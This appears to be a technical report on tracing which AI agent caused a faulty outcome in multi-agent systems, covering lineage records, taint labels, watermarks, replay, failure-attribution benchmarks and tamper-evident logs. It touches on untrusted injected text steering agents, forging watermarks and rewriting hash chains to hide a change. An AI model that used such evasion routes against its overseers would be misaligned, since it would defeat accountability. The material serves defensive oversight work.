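1. When a message arrives, the handler checks its authentication and writes the result in a header.
2. The handler makes its changes and signs the new version as the message leaves.
3. The handler adds a seal, which is a signature over these two headers and those of earlier handlers. The seal doesn't cover the body of the message.

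If S did the same, its summary would include a signed statement that A's signature was valid when S received A's message. B couldn't repeat that check without the original text, so Andersen and colleagues compare such a statement to testimony rather than to hard evidence that anyone can examine.

Earlier handlers' signatures are still useful after they stop matching. A receiver can test them from newest to oldest to find roughly where the message last changed. Suppose three handlers signed a message, and the third and second signatures still match but the first doesn't. The last change then happened between the first and second signatures. That could be enough for an investigator deciding which intermediary to question.

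*Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) describes two serious weaknesses in ARC. It could show which handler had changed a message but not what had changed. A dishonest handler could also produce a valid chain, so receivers had to decide which handlers to believe. Nobody managed to build a reputation system that covered the whole internet, so receivers relied on lists of handlers they already trusted.

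In their draft, Adams and Levine ask the IETF to retire ARC, but report that it was useful inside single organisations, where operators used it to detect unexpected changes between their own servers. A company that runs A, S and B itself is in a similar position, but two companies whose agents exchange summaries would first have to decide whether to trust each other.

### Recording how to undo a change

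ARC's intended successor also records the changes. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026) describe it in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, an IETF working group draft dated 1 November 2026 that is not yet a standard.

Under DKIM2, a handler that changes a message must add a "recipe" for restoring the previous version. If a mailing list adds a three-line footer to a 12-line message, the recipe for the body is:

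`{"b": [{"c": [1, 12]}]}`

This tells the receiver to copy lines 1 to 12 and leave out the rest. If a handler had instead replaced the first line, the recipe would have to supply the old one:

`{"b": [{"d": ["invoice 114, EUR 4,800, account ending 22"]}, {"c": [2, 12]}]}`

The receiver follows the recipe, hashes the result and compares it with the hash that the previous handler signed. A false recipe won't reproduce the signed text, so a handler can't alter the account number and then misreport what it was before. This is stronger evidence than a handler's statement under ARC, because the receiver can check it.

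Recipes work much better for small edits than for summaries. In *A method for describing changes made to an email*, an earlier draft on the same technique, Gondwana (2025) expected people to use it mainly for removing added data, "rather than large complex changes". If no line of the original survives in S's summary, the recipe has to contain the whole original. A recipe also restores only one previous version, whereas S's summary has 40 inputs. And if S had redacted personal data, the recipe would restore it.

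For cases like these, a handler can declare that nobody can restore the earlier body. Clayton and colleagues expect this only where the handler has a contract with the next recipient, as a security gateway might, and they warn that forwarding such a message further could fail. Even for ordinary email, some handlers may not provide recipes for the body. *A Deployment Profile for DKIM2 via Milter Interface* (Moccia, 2026), an individual's draft from August, makes them optional so that operators can add DKIM2 without modifying the core of their mail software.

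### A lineage record for the summary

Agents need a record that can list many inputs and that still works when nobody can undo the change. A lineage record does this by storing hashes of what went into a rewrite and what came out. S's software could write the following for the payment run (with the hashes and signature shortened):

```
{
  "record": "s1",
  "operation": "summarise",
  "rewriter": "agent-S/3",
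  "inputs": [
    { "record": "g1", "hash": "sha256:8c1f..." },
    { "record": "g2", "hash": "sha256:40ab..." }
  ],
  "output": "sha256:e07b...",
  "time": "2026-10-05T16:00:04Z",
  "signature": "5dQx..."
}
```

The real record would have 40 inputs. The signature covers all the other fields, so nobody without S's key can later swap one input for another.

An investigator would use the record as follows:

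1. Hash the summary that B read, and find the record with the same output hash.
2. Verify S's signature on the record.
3. Look up the stored text of each input and check that it matches the input's hash.
4. Check that the party that sent each input has a record with the same hash as its output.
5. Compare the account numbers in the inputs with those in the summary.

The fourth step prevents S from inventing an input. If S claimed that the gateway had sent it 71, the gateway's record would have a different hash. The hashes are useful even if S has deleted the texts, because A can produce its own copy of the message and the investigator can check it against the hash.

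Leaving out an input is easier than inventing one. If S's software added an old supplier record to the prompt and didn't list it, the lineage record would still look complete. An investigator could find the omission by comparing the listed inputs with a kernel tap's copy of what S sent to its model. If the missing input was a message that came through the gateway, the gateway's delivery log would be enough for the comparison.

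A record for the whole summary still doesn't show which line came from which input. To fix this, S's software can call the model once for each invoice and put the 40 lines together itself. Each line then has its own record with one input. The model also can't swap the accounts of invoices 114 and 115, because it never reads both in the same call. If the instructions take 500 tokens, repeating them adds about 19,500 tokens to the payment run, a modest increase for a task that handles payments. However, the model can no longer compare invoices, for example to notice that a supplier has billed twice.

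How much an automatic check can establish depends on the kind of rewrite:

| Rewrite | Can a receiver restore the original from the new text? | Check that software can run |
|---|---|---|
| Added footer or notice | Yes, by removing the added lines | Restore the original and compare hashes |
| Redaction | No, unless the rewriter discloses what it removed | Confirm that everything left appears in the original, in the same order |
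| Translation | No | Compare numbers, dates and account details |
| Summary | No | Compare the account and amount for each invoice with that invoice's own message |

The last three checks need the original text, so somebody has to keep it. None can confirm that a translation or summary preserved the meaning of a sentence.

### PROV and PROV-AGENT

Companies can exchange lineage records more easily if they use the same terms. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard provides a widely used set, and *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends it to AI agents. PROV has three basic classes. An *entity* is a piece of data, an *activity* is a process, and an *agent* is the person or software responsible for it.

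In the payment example, A's message and the summary are entities, S's model call is an activity, and S is an agent. PROV connects them with named relations:

- The model call *used* A's message.
- The summary *wasGeneratedBy* the model call.
- The model call *wasAssociatedWith* S.
- The summary *wasAttributedTo* S.
- B's decision to pay *wasInformedBy* S's model call.

These relations point from a result back to what came before it, which is the direction an investigator usually wants to follow. The term "attribution" could mislead, because PROV attributes the whole summary to S for producing it, even if S copied every account number from someone else. Attribution therefore identifies the rewriter, who may not be the origin.

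PROV-AGENT adds classes for AI agents, their tools, their model calls, and the prompts and responses. To record them, a developer adds one line of code to each tool's function and wraps the model. This wrapper saves the prompt, the response, and details such as the model's name and settings. The software then links each tool run to the model calls that informed it, and none of this requires a report from the model.

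Souza and colleagues applied it to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effect of several possible settings for the next layer, and an agent running GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice influences the next, so one bad choice early on can affect thousands of later layers. The records let a researcher trace a faulty layer back to the first bad choice and the prompt and sensor data behind it. Souza and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

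The company can also follow the same records in the other direction. Once it knows S's summary was wrong, it can look up every activity that used the summary and find any other payments that went to the wrong account.

### Labels that follow untrusted data

Unlike a lineage record, which helps after the payment, a label can help before it. The system labels data when it enters, for example as "from outside the company", and copies the label to anything made from that data. Before a risky action, it checks the labels on the data the action would use. In their survey, Wang and colleagues list three such systems for AI agents: CaMeL, Fides and NeuroTaint. Only CaMeL's paper had passed peer review at the time, so they advise more caution about research in this area.

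Labelling requires a list of the places where data enters, called sources, and a list of the actions to guard, called sinks. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), the paper on NeuroTaint, gives such lists for many common toolkits for building agents. The sources include tools that recall entries from an agent's memory. Otherwise, an agent could remove a label by saving the data and reading it back later. The sinks include sending an email, writing a file, changing a customer's record and publishing code.

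Zhang's Agent libOS, the runtime described earlier, stores the labels itself, outside the model. They record how sensitive the data is, whose it is and how far the system trusts it. Messages between agents keep their labels, so an agent can't shed a label by passing the data to a helper. For each action, the runtime can also require a minimum level of integrity, meaning how reliable the data's source is:

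integrity(data) ≥ minimum integrity(action)

A person can give one-time approval to send sensitive data to a particular recipient, but this doesn't raise the data's integrity. If the payment tool required high integrity for account numbers, it could accept a number from the company's supplier register but not one from an invoice, even if someone had approved the invoice number's release. In tests of the full runtime, Zhang reports no unauthorised effects and no wrongly denied actions, each out of 119 cases. With so few cases, the true rates could still be as high as about 2.5%.

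Labels work well in ordinary code, where software can observe each step that copies a value from one place to another. A language model has no such visible steps. It reads all its inputs as one sequence, and any word it writes may depend on any of them. A cautious system therefore has to assume that the output depends on every input:

integrity(output) = lowest integrity among the inputs

sensitivity(output) = highest sensitivity among the inputs

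This makes labels spread quickly. If 2% of messages contain untrusted text, a summary of ten messages has an 18% chance of getting the "untrusted" label (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and a summary of 40 has a 55% chance. If an orchestrator reads ten summaries of ten messages each, its answer has an 87% chance. In the payment example, every invoice comes from outside the company, so every summary would have the label, and a rule against paying from untrusted data would stop all payments.

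Ignoring inputs whose words don't appear in the output would be a risky way to reduce this. Suppose an invoice contains the sentence "late payment will stop all deliveries", and B pays that invoice first. The sentence influenced B, but none of its words appear in the payment order. This is an implicit flow. *Ghost in the Agent* includes 40 test scenarios for implicit flows that work through an agent's decisions.

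Giving the model less to read at once is safer. If S's software makes a separate call for each invoice, a suspicious invoice affects only its own line of the summary. The software can also label fields separately and take the account number from the supplier register, so the invoice supplies only the amount and the invoice number. The payment then doesn't depend on an account number that a model has rewritten.

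### An experiment with five agents in a row

Cao and Dou (2026) measured how much a claim changes when agents pass it along, and whether sending a record with it helps. Their paper, *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, uses claims from FEVER, a dataset for testing fact-checking systems. They chose claims that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

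Each claim went through five agents. Every agent received the previous agent's text and had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, but was given no evidence to verify it with. The five models were small and open: Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, and versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Granite 3.3 with 7 or 8 billion. Cao and Dou ran a chain of five copies of each model, and one mixed chain in the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Granite. They repeated every run three times with different random seeds.

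In the baseline, the agents passed on plain text. In the other condition, each agent received a structured record with the claim, its source, whether evidence supported it, the evidence and the list of earlier steps, and had to return a record with the same structure.

Cao and Dou compared each output with the original claim using a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another. An output counted as equivalent if it and the claim implied each other, each with a probability of at least 30%, and the probability of a contradiction was below 65%. An output that implied the claim but added something counted as expanded. For example, "the film came out in 2002 and won three awards" expands "the film came out in 2002". They chose the thresholds that gave the best results on 145 outputs with labels that a language model had assigned and a person had corrected.

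The results after the fifth agent were as follows:

| Result after five agents | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contracted (kept only part of the claim) | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted the claim | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
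| Drifted or lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |
| Unsupported share of the statements in an output | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |
| Semantic drift | 0.104 | 0.006 | 0.194 | 0.007 |

(Semantic drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the vectors for the original claim and the output, so 0 means no measured change.)

Without a record, a fifth of the mixed chain's final outputs contradicted the original claim. An investigator who had only the last text would in many cases be looking at a statement that the first agent never made. The damage also came at different points in the two kinds of chain:

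| Equivalent to the original | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, text only | 74.73% | 68.91% | 65.84% | 63.99% | 62.67% |
| Mixed models, text only | 93.53% | 90.33% | 79.27% | 41.60% | 31.33% |

When one model did all the work, most of the change happened at the first step. In the mixed chain, the share of equivalent outputs fell by nearly 38 percentage points at the fourth agent, Mistral. Mistral may be worse at this task, or the text it received may already have been degraded. Cao and Dou tested the models in only one order, so their results can't separate these explanations or show that mixing models is itself harmful. The choice of model clearly matters, though. Qwen kept 93.53% of claims equivalent as the first agent in the mixed chain. If it did as well at the start of its own chain, the other four models averaged only about 70%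 at the start of theirs.

The improvement with a record is large, but its cause is unclear because Cao and Dou didn't test the parts of the record separately. The structured format puts the claim in its own field, and a model may copy a field where it would have reworded a loose sentence. If so, most of the improvement came from the format and little from the information about sources. FEVER's claims are also short enough to copy unchanged, whereas S has to condense 40 messages into a summary.

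### Why software should keep the record

The agents in Cao and Dou's experiment had to pass on the record as well as the claim, and they often damaged it. An agent's output passed only if it had the right structure and the agent had returned the support status, source, evidence and history it received:

| Record returned correctly | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
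| One model | 90.51% | 84.32% | 91.92% | 93.57% | 91.45% |
| Mixed models | 100% | 100% | 99.67% | 64.60% | 99.93% |

Each rate applies to a single step, and an investigator needs the record to survive all five. If failures at different steps were independent, the share of one-model runs with no failure would be:

0.9051 × 0.8432 × 0.9192 × 0.9357 × 0.9145 ≈ 0.60

The true share could be anywhere from 52%, if no run failed more than once, to 84%, if the failures were concentrated in as few runs as possible. For the mixed chain, it must be about 64%, because almost all the failures happened at one step.

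The fifth agent's 99.93% is especially easy to misread because Cao and Dou compared each output with the record that the agent had received, not with the original. An agent that faithfully copies a damaged record gets a perfect score. Cao and Dou point out that the figure doesn't show that records were preserved along the whole chain.

Ordinary software could have copied these fields without error. The agents can still read the record, because reading it may have helped keep the claims stable, but the software should pass its own copy to the next agent and ignore the model's version. PROV-AGENT's wrapper and Zhang's runtime both keep their records outside the model.

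The status is the one field that software shouldn't copy blindly when a model changes a claim. If the old status was "supported", copying it would mark the new text as supported even though nobody had checked it. The status should therefore be tied to the hash of the text that was checked. When the hash changes, the new text should start as "unchecked", with a link to the text it came from.

In the payment example, the line for invoice 114 in S's summary would start as unchecked. Before B could act on it, the software would follow the link to A's message, compare the account numbers and find 71 in one and 22 in the other. This requires S's operator to run such software. If S belongs to another company that keeps no lineage records, B's company has only the text of the summary.

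## Inferring the author when no identifiers survive

When only the text of the summary is left, investigators can still try to identify the agent behind account 71, but every method depends on something someone prepared or kept beforehand.

| Method | What must exist beforehand | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Keyed signal | A secret key for each agent, and software that applied it as the agent wrote | The agent that generated the present wording |
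| Similarity search | Stored messages with known senders | Earlier messages with the same content |
| Writing style | Samples of each candidate's writing | The model or agent that the text most resembles |
| Replay | A saved state from which the agents can run again | The message that changed the outcome |

### A simple watermark

A keyed signal, or watermark, is a statistical pattern that software adds while a model generates text. In a simple version, the software uses an agent's key to choose half of the tokens in the model's vocabulary and makes them slightly more likely to appear. A reader won't notice, but a long text will contain more of these tokens than chance would produce.

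To test a text, the holder of the key counts its tokens (*n*) and those on the list (*g*), then computes how far the count is above the expected half, in standard deviations:

z = (g − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

If 65 of 100 tokens are on the list, z is 15 ÷ 5 = 3. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one unmarked text in 740 would score at least that high. With 13 of 20 tokens on the list, the share is the same, but z is only 1.3, and roughly one unmarked text in ten would score at least that high.

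Watermarks work much better in long passages of ordinary prose than in messages like agent A's about invoice 114. That message has fewer than 20 tokens, and there are almost no alternatives for most of them. The amount must be 4,800 and the account must end in 22, so the watermarking software can't favour other tokens there without introducing errors.

An investigator who doesn't know the author has to try every candidate's key, and each attempt is another chance of a false match. If 50 agents each have a key, 49 of the keys are wrong for any given text. The chance that at least one of them scores 3 or more is:

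1 − (1 − 0.00135)⁴⁹ ≈ 6%

About 64 out of 1,000 messages would match an agent that didn't write them. Raising the threshold to 3.5 reduces the share of false matches to about 1%, but a text with 65% of its tokens on the list then needs about 136 tokens to pass, up from 100.

### Finding where one author stops and the next begins

A report may contain passages from several agents with nothing to mark the joins. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, describe a watermark for this case, which they call Implicit Execution Tracing. Each agent's software applies its key to every token:

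1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a score. The software shuffles the vocabulary into an order that depends on the agent's key and the preceding token.
2. It adds a small pattern to the shuffled scores. The pattern is specific to the agent, and a setting called κ (kappa) controls its strength.
3. It restores the original order, and the model picks its next token from the adjusted scores.

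An auditor holds a registry of all the keys. For each token *j* and each agent *a*, the auditor repeats the shuffle with that agent's key and looks up the value of the agent's pattern at the token's position, *x*ⱼ(*a*). These values average roughly zero under a wrong key and more than zero under the right one. Single tokens are too noisy to be useful, so the auditor averages over a window of 64, which moves 16 tokens at a time:

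f(t, a) = (x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + … + x_{t+63}(a)) ÷ 64

The auditor then calculates how far the best-scoring agent leads the runner-up:

margin(t) = f(t, best agent) − f(t, second-best agent)

The margin tends to shrink when the window covers the end of one agent's text and the start of another's, because neither key fits all of it. To locate the change, the auditor keeps a running total of how far the margin is from its average in the current segment:

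C(t) = sum of (margin(i) − average margin), from the start of the segment to t

If the largest value of |C(t)| exceeds a threshold, the auditor places a boundary at that point and continues with the rest of the text. Finally, the auditor attributes each segment to the agent with the dominant score in it.

Nian and colleagues tested this on transcripts from teams of four, five and six agents, connected in a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 samples for each combination. Every agent ran on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. The method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. They also tested two ordinary watermarks, giving each agent its own key, and these assigned 74–84% correctly.

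The difference was larger for the order in which the agents' contributions appear in the final text. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true transitions between agents, the new method scored 0.91–0.95, while the better of the ordinary watermarks scored 0.40–0.62. The order in the text may differ from the order in which the agents worked or sent each other messages.

Accuracy depends on the size of the window. In the four-agent chain, it was about 81% with 16 tokens and 86% with 64. With 256 tokens, two runs gave 77% and 64%, probably because such a wide window often mixes several authors. A one-line payment message would not fill even the standard window.

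Adding keys for inactive agents barely reduced accuracy, which fell from 86.3% to 86.0% when the registry for the four-agent chain grew from four keys to 12. But every author in that test had a key. The method assigns each segment to whichever registered agent scores best, so it would wrongly attribute a passage by a person or an unregistered agent to one of the registered agents. An auditor should therefore require a minimum score before attributing a segment to any agent.

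The watermark didn't measurably reduce the agents' accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics. Each test had only 100 problems, though, so it could easily have missed a drop of several percentage points.

A more serious limitation is that all the agents have to cooperate. Their software must apply the right key, and their operators must give the auditor a copy. An operator that rents a model through a vendor's interface may be unable to adjust the model's token scores. Nian and colleagues do not consider agents that try to remove or forge the signal. Forgery would matter in a dispute between companies, because anyone with a copy of an agent's key, including the auditor, could produce text with that agent's signal.

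### What a later agent's paraphrase does to the signal

A paraphrase replaces tokens, and the new tokens don't have the original agent's signal. Suppose A wrote 100 tokens, 65 of them on its list. A later agent keeps half of the tokens, scattered through the text, and replaces the rest with unmarked ones. The expected share on A's list falls to:

0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 50% = 57.5%

That gives a z of 1.5, and the text would have to be 400 tokens long to reach 3. The loss is greater if the list depends on the preceding token, as the shuffle does in Implicit Execution Tracing. A token then counts only if it and the token before it both survive, which happens for about a quarter of tokens. The share falls to 53.75%, and the text would need 1,600 tokens to reach a z of 3.

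Nian and colleagues' own tests of altered text gave better results than this calculation might suggest. They tested the four-agent chain and told the auditor where the true boundaries were. Cutting off the last quarter of the text reduced token accuracy by 0.6%, and replacing a tenth of the text with unmarked text reduced it by 5.6%. Translating the text into another language and back reduced accuracy by 2.4% for French and 5.3% for Chinese.

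These changes were fairly mild, since both translations kept much of the original wording. Picking the most likely author from four agents, given a long segment, also requires much less signal than identifying one of 50 from a short line. Nian and colleagues didn't test a summary by another agent, and they expect the signal to weaken as rewriting gets heavier.

If S also has a key, its summary will contain S's signal throughout, even where the facts came from A. The signal correctly identifies S as the agent that generated the words, but it doesn't show where the account number came from. To trace the number, an investigator would need a lineage record or a copy of an earlier message to compare.

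### Searching stored messages

A company that has kept its agents' messages and reliable records of who sent them can search those messages for the content of a disputed text. This works even if the agents had no keys. If a summary has removed nearly all the original wording, some searchable facts, such as account numbers, may survive.

The most useful things to search for are those that few other messages contain. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, describe a program that links the steps of an agent's log through numbers, identifiers and quoted text that appear in more than one step. It ignores anything already in the task description and measures how rare each remaining item is:

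rarity = ln(number of records ÷ number of records that contain the item)

The program keeps items that score at least 1.4, meaning they appear in at most about a quarter of the records. In a store of 1,000 messages, an account number that appears in three messages would score 5.8, while "EUR" would score 0.1 if it appeared in 900. An investigator should search for the full account number rather than just its last two digits, because about ten of 1,000 suppliers would have accounts ending in 71.

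Literal matches between agents' text are common. Luo and colleagues found that repeated passages made up 24% of the text they examined in actions and tool outputs from long multi-agent logs. Spelling and formatting can still vary, so it helps to compare fragments as well as whole words. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each record by its words and by runs of three to five characters, so two records can match on part of a tool's name or an error message.

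If an agent has paraphrased everything, the investigator can compare the messages' embedding vectors. Changing an account number in a message barely changes its vector, so the comparison only finds possible matches, and somebody then has to check their account numbers directly.

A match doesn't prove that one agent copied the other, since both may have read the same invoice. The earliest matching message may also be a copy of something nobody stored. Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than shared facts. Many agents could have obtained the correct account number independently, but if a wrong number appears in only one earlier message, that message is a likely source. In their survey of execution records, Wang and colleagues call a link that shows only a possible contribution a "candidate" link. That label also suits search results.

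Large stores produce more coincidences. If one unrelated message in 100,000 passes the similarity threshold, a search of a million messages will return about ten false matches. Dates can eliminate some of them, because an agent can't have copied a message that didn't yet exist. (A later section describes how investigators matched messages to transcripts, by hand and with a model, after the July 2026 incident.)

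### Writing style

Attributing a message by its style takes less preparation than watermarking because nobody has to change how the agents write. An investigator collects text by each candidate, trains a classifier on features such as word choice, punctuation and formatting, and checks which candidate's writing the message most resembles. Models from different developers tend to write differently, so this may narrow the search to one model.

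It is much harder to distinguish agents that run on the same model. Suppose an investigator has the model and the prompts that A and S received, including everything in their memories. The evidence that A wrote the text rather than S is:

log P(text | A's prompt) − log P(text | S's prompt)

P is the probability that the model would produce the text from that prompt. If the two prompts are identical, the result is zero for any text, and no classifier can do better than guessing which agent wrote it.

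In practice, the agents' instructions and memories differ. If each token's natural log-probability is on average only 0.1 higher under A's prompt than under S's, a 64-token text is about 600 times more probable under A's. But much of this difference may come from content, since an agent that has just read invoice 114 is more likely to write "114". The calculation also requires complete saved prompts and access to the model's token probabilities.

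The task is difficult without such records. As baselines, Nian and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 the transcripts from agents that all ran on Llama 3.1 8B, along with the number of agents, and asked them to work out which agent wrote what. The models assigned 28–32% of tokens correctly with four agents and 19–22% with six, compared with 25% and 17% for guessing.

A statistical method did much better, at 73–77%. It compared the text with a prototype of each agent and assumed that authors seldom switch. It may have relied on the agents' roles rather than their style. It may also have relied on the layout, since a program that only split the text at simple separators reached 45–71%.

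An agent's wording may also depend on its conversation partner. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tried to detect failed customer-service tasks by measuring how much an agent's text differed from its text in successful ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, a failed task scored higher than a successful one about 80% of the time. When an open model played the customer, this fell to 55%, barely better than chance. Although the experiment didn't test authorship, a style profile collected in one setting could become unreliable in another for the same reason.

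Like a watermark, style is a property of the present wording. If S rewrites A's message, the result will mostly have S's style.

### Rerunning the task with a message changed

Authorship doesn't show whether a message made a difference. The test for that is the rerun described earlier, known as counterfactual replay. For the payment, the investigator compares how often B pays the wrong account with the original summary and with a version in which 22 replaces 71:

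influence = share of runs that pay 71 with the original − share that pay 71 with the changed version

If B pays 71 in 18 of 20 runs with the original summary and 2 of 20 with the changed version, the influence is 80 percentage points, give or take about 19. If the counts are instead 5 and 3, it is 10 points, give or take about 25, so the summary may have had no effect at all.

Changing a detail and removing the whole message test different things. If the investigator deletes the line for invoice 114, B may pay nobody. This shows that B needed the line in order to pay, but not that the line determined which account B paid. The investigator can test that by replacing only the account number.

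Replay can also miss a cause when two messages contain the same wrong number. If both the summary and an old supplier record give 71, changing either one alone may leave the payment the same, so the investigator has to change both. Testing pairs takes many more runs. At 20 runs per test, testing 40 messages one at a time takes 800 runs, while testing every pair takes 15,600. A similarity search can reduce the number of runs by finding the few messages that contain 71. The runs should use a simulated bank so that no money moves.

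Researchers also use replay to train and test automatic investigation systems. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists several. AgenTracer reruns tasks with changes and inserts faults to create training examples, while REFLECT and CausalFlow assess responsibility by using patched replays or changing individual steps.

Sometimes no single step causes the failure. Naagarajan and Streif used replay on 596 failed airline and retail tasks to look for an action that had put the goal out of reach, and found one in only 66 (11%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible. The share depends heavily on the type of task. In a telecoms test with a different model, 87% of failures had such an action. A payment to the wrong account is also likely to be such an action, because the company may be unable to get the money back.

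### Finding the responsible agent and step

When replay is impractical, an investigator can ask a language model to read the log and judge where the task went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to measure how well this works. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Of the failures, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system.

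The benchmark defines a decisive error through a hypothetical replay. Let Z be 1 if a task fails and 0 if it succeeds. If agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*, replace that action with a correct one and let the later steps adjust. The mistake is decisive if:

Z(original task) = 1 and Z(task with step t corrected) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts as the answer. To label the logs, Zhang and colleagues had three experts read them and judge which correction would have saved the task. This took about 84 hours in total. Each expert was uncertain about 15–30% of the cases they labelled, which they settled by discussion.

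In 2025, the best methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Their accuracy on the exact step was no better than a crude guess. Naagarajan and Streif calculated that always naming the first step is right about 16% of the time on the algorithm-assembled cases. On the other cases, always naming the last step is right 12% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the best method Zhang and colleagues reported.

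Newer methods do much better, partly because they reconstruct how information passed between the steps. Deng and colleagues first map which steps used the results of earlier ones. They then trace each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects, and a language model judges which correction would have made the task succeed. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), a model starts from a suspicious part of the log and works backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier step only if it can confirm from the log that the error was already there. In the payment example, the model would trace the error from B's payment to S's summary and stop there, because S had received 22.

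| Method and model | Cases | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results in 2025 | All | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | All | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | All | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Algorithm-assembled teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Magentic-One | 63.8% | 29.3% |

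The rows aren't strictly comparable because Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each task, which makes the mistake easier to find, while Bakish and colleagues withheld it. Some of the progress comes from better models. With only the raw log, Claude Opus 5 found the exact step in 46.4% of the algorithm-assembled cases. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 20.6% to 48.4% when Bakish and colleagues merely grouped consecutive steps by the same agent.

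Naming the right agent is easier than finding the right step because there are fewer agents than steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the Magentic-One cases but the right step in only 6.9%. It often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason, so a developer who relied on its answer might repair something that wasn't broken.

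High scores on other benchmarks call for some caution. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 logs in which researchers deliberately inserted an error, according to *CatchBench* (2026). Duan and colleagues' trained system found the exact step in 90.9% of the text cases from this collection, but in 27.1% of 218 natural failures from another. It had far fewer natural failures to learn from, which may explain part of the gap. But Deng and colleagues' method, which they didn't train on such examples, also did better on inserted errors (80.3%) than on natural failures (52.7%). Longer logs also make the task harder. Luo and colleagues' best result was 23.6% on logs that averaged 156 steps.

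These methods also require knowing which agent took each step. Nian and colleagues removed the names from Who&When logs and asked a small Llama model to find the responsible agent. Its accuracy fell from 54% to 4%, and names recovered from keyed signals brought it back to 24%. A large improvement over 4% was to be expected, since a model can hardly name an agent whose name isn't in the log. The remaining gap is more informative, because accuracy with the recovered names was still less than half of the original.

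### When the author is not the cause

Suppose a watermark shows that S generated the line with the wrong account number, 71. The investigator changes the number to 22, and B still pays account 71 in 19 of 20 runs because it relies on an old supplier record. S's error therefore made almost no difference to the payment, which depended mainly on the record. The investigator next needs to find out who wrote that record.

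The reverse can happen too. A's message might give the correct account and add "urgent, skip the usual check". If B then pays an account that the check would have rejected, A influenced the payment without writing any of the wrong digits, so a search for 71 would not find A's message.

Deng and colleagues give a real example from Who&When. One agent retrieved a table of films, and a second used it to count the titles that two rankings had in common. The second agent overlooked a film in the table, and a later step gave the total as five instead of six. Searching for the author of the wrong total would lead to that later step, but the decisive mistake was the comparison before it. Duan and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which one agent repeats another's false claim, so the error appears in both agents' messages.

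Even replay may identify more than one responsible agent. If S wrote 71 and B failed to compare it with the supplier register, correcting either mistake would have prevented the payment. Under Who&When's rule, S is responsible because its mistake came first, but the rule is a convention for choosing a single answer. Failures with several errors are common. In TRAIL, a collection of annotated agent logs, 81% of the 143 logs that Naagarajan and Streif examined contained more than one error, with an average of about four. A company that can fix only one mistake may do better to add B's missing check, which would also catch wrong account numbers from sources other than S.

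## Keeping message logs complete, unaltered and confidential

An investigator can blame agent S for account 71 only if the stored messages are reliable. A log is unreliable if someone has changed a record, if a record is missing, or if a record was false when the software wrote it. Most techniques for protecting logs deal with only one of these problems.

### A hash chain on three payment records

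A hash chain reveals later changes. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, and its own hash covers both its text and that earlier hash:

hash of record n = H(text of record n, hash of record n − 1)

The payment could produce these three records (with invented hashes, shortened to four characters):

| Record | Text | Hash of previous record | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to S: invoice 114, EUR 4,800, account ending 22 | none | 5a0c |
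| 2 | S to B: invoice 114, EUR 4,800, account ending 71 | 5a0c | e93b |
| 3 | B to bank: pay EUR 4,800 to account ending 71 | e93b | 17d4 |

Suppose someone who wants to protect S changes 22 to 71 in record 1. The record's hash becomes b6e2, but record 2 still contains the old hash, 5a0c. Because anyone can calculate a hash, the forger can put b6e2 in record 2, which changes the hash of record 2, and then correct record 3 in the same way. The chain is then consistent again. The forgery fails only if somebody outside the forger's reach has kept the old final hash, 17d4, which is enough to reveal a change to any of the three records.

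Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this on synthetic logs of 10,000 agent actions, tampering with each log at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed changes to the last record because no later record contained its hash. It also missed all ten forks, in which an attacker writes an internally consistent alternative history. The researchers caught every fork once they had published hashes of the original log on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls.

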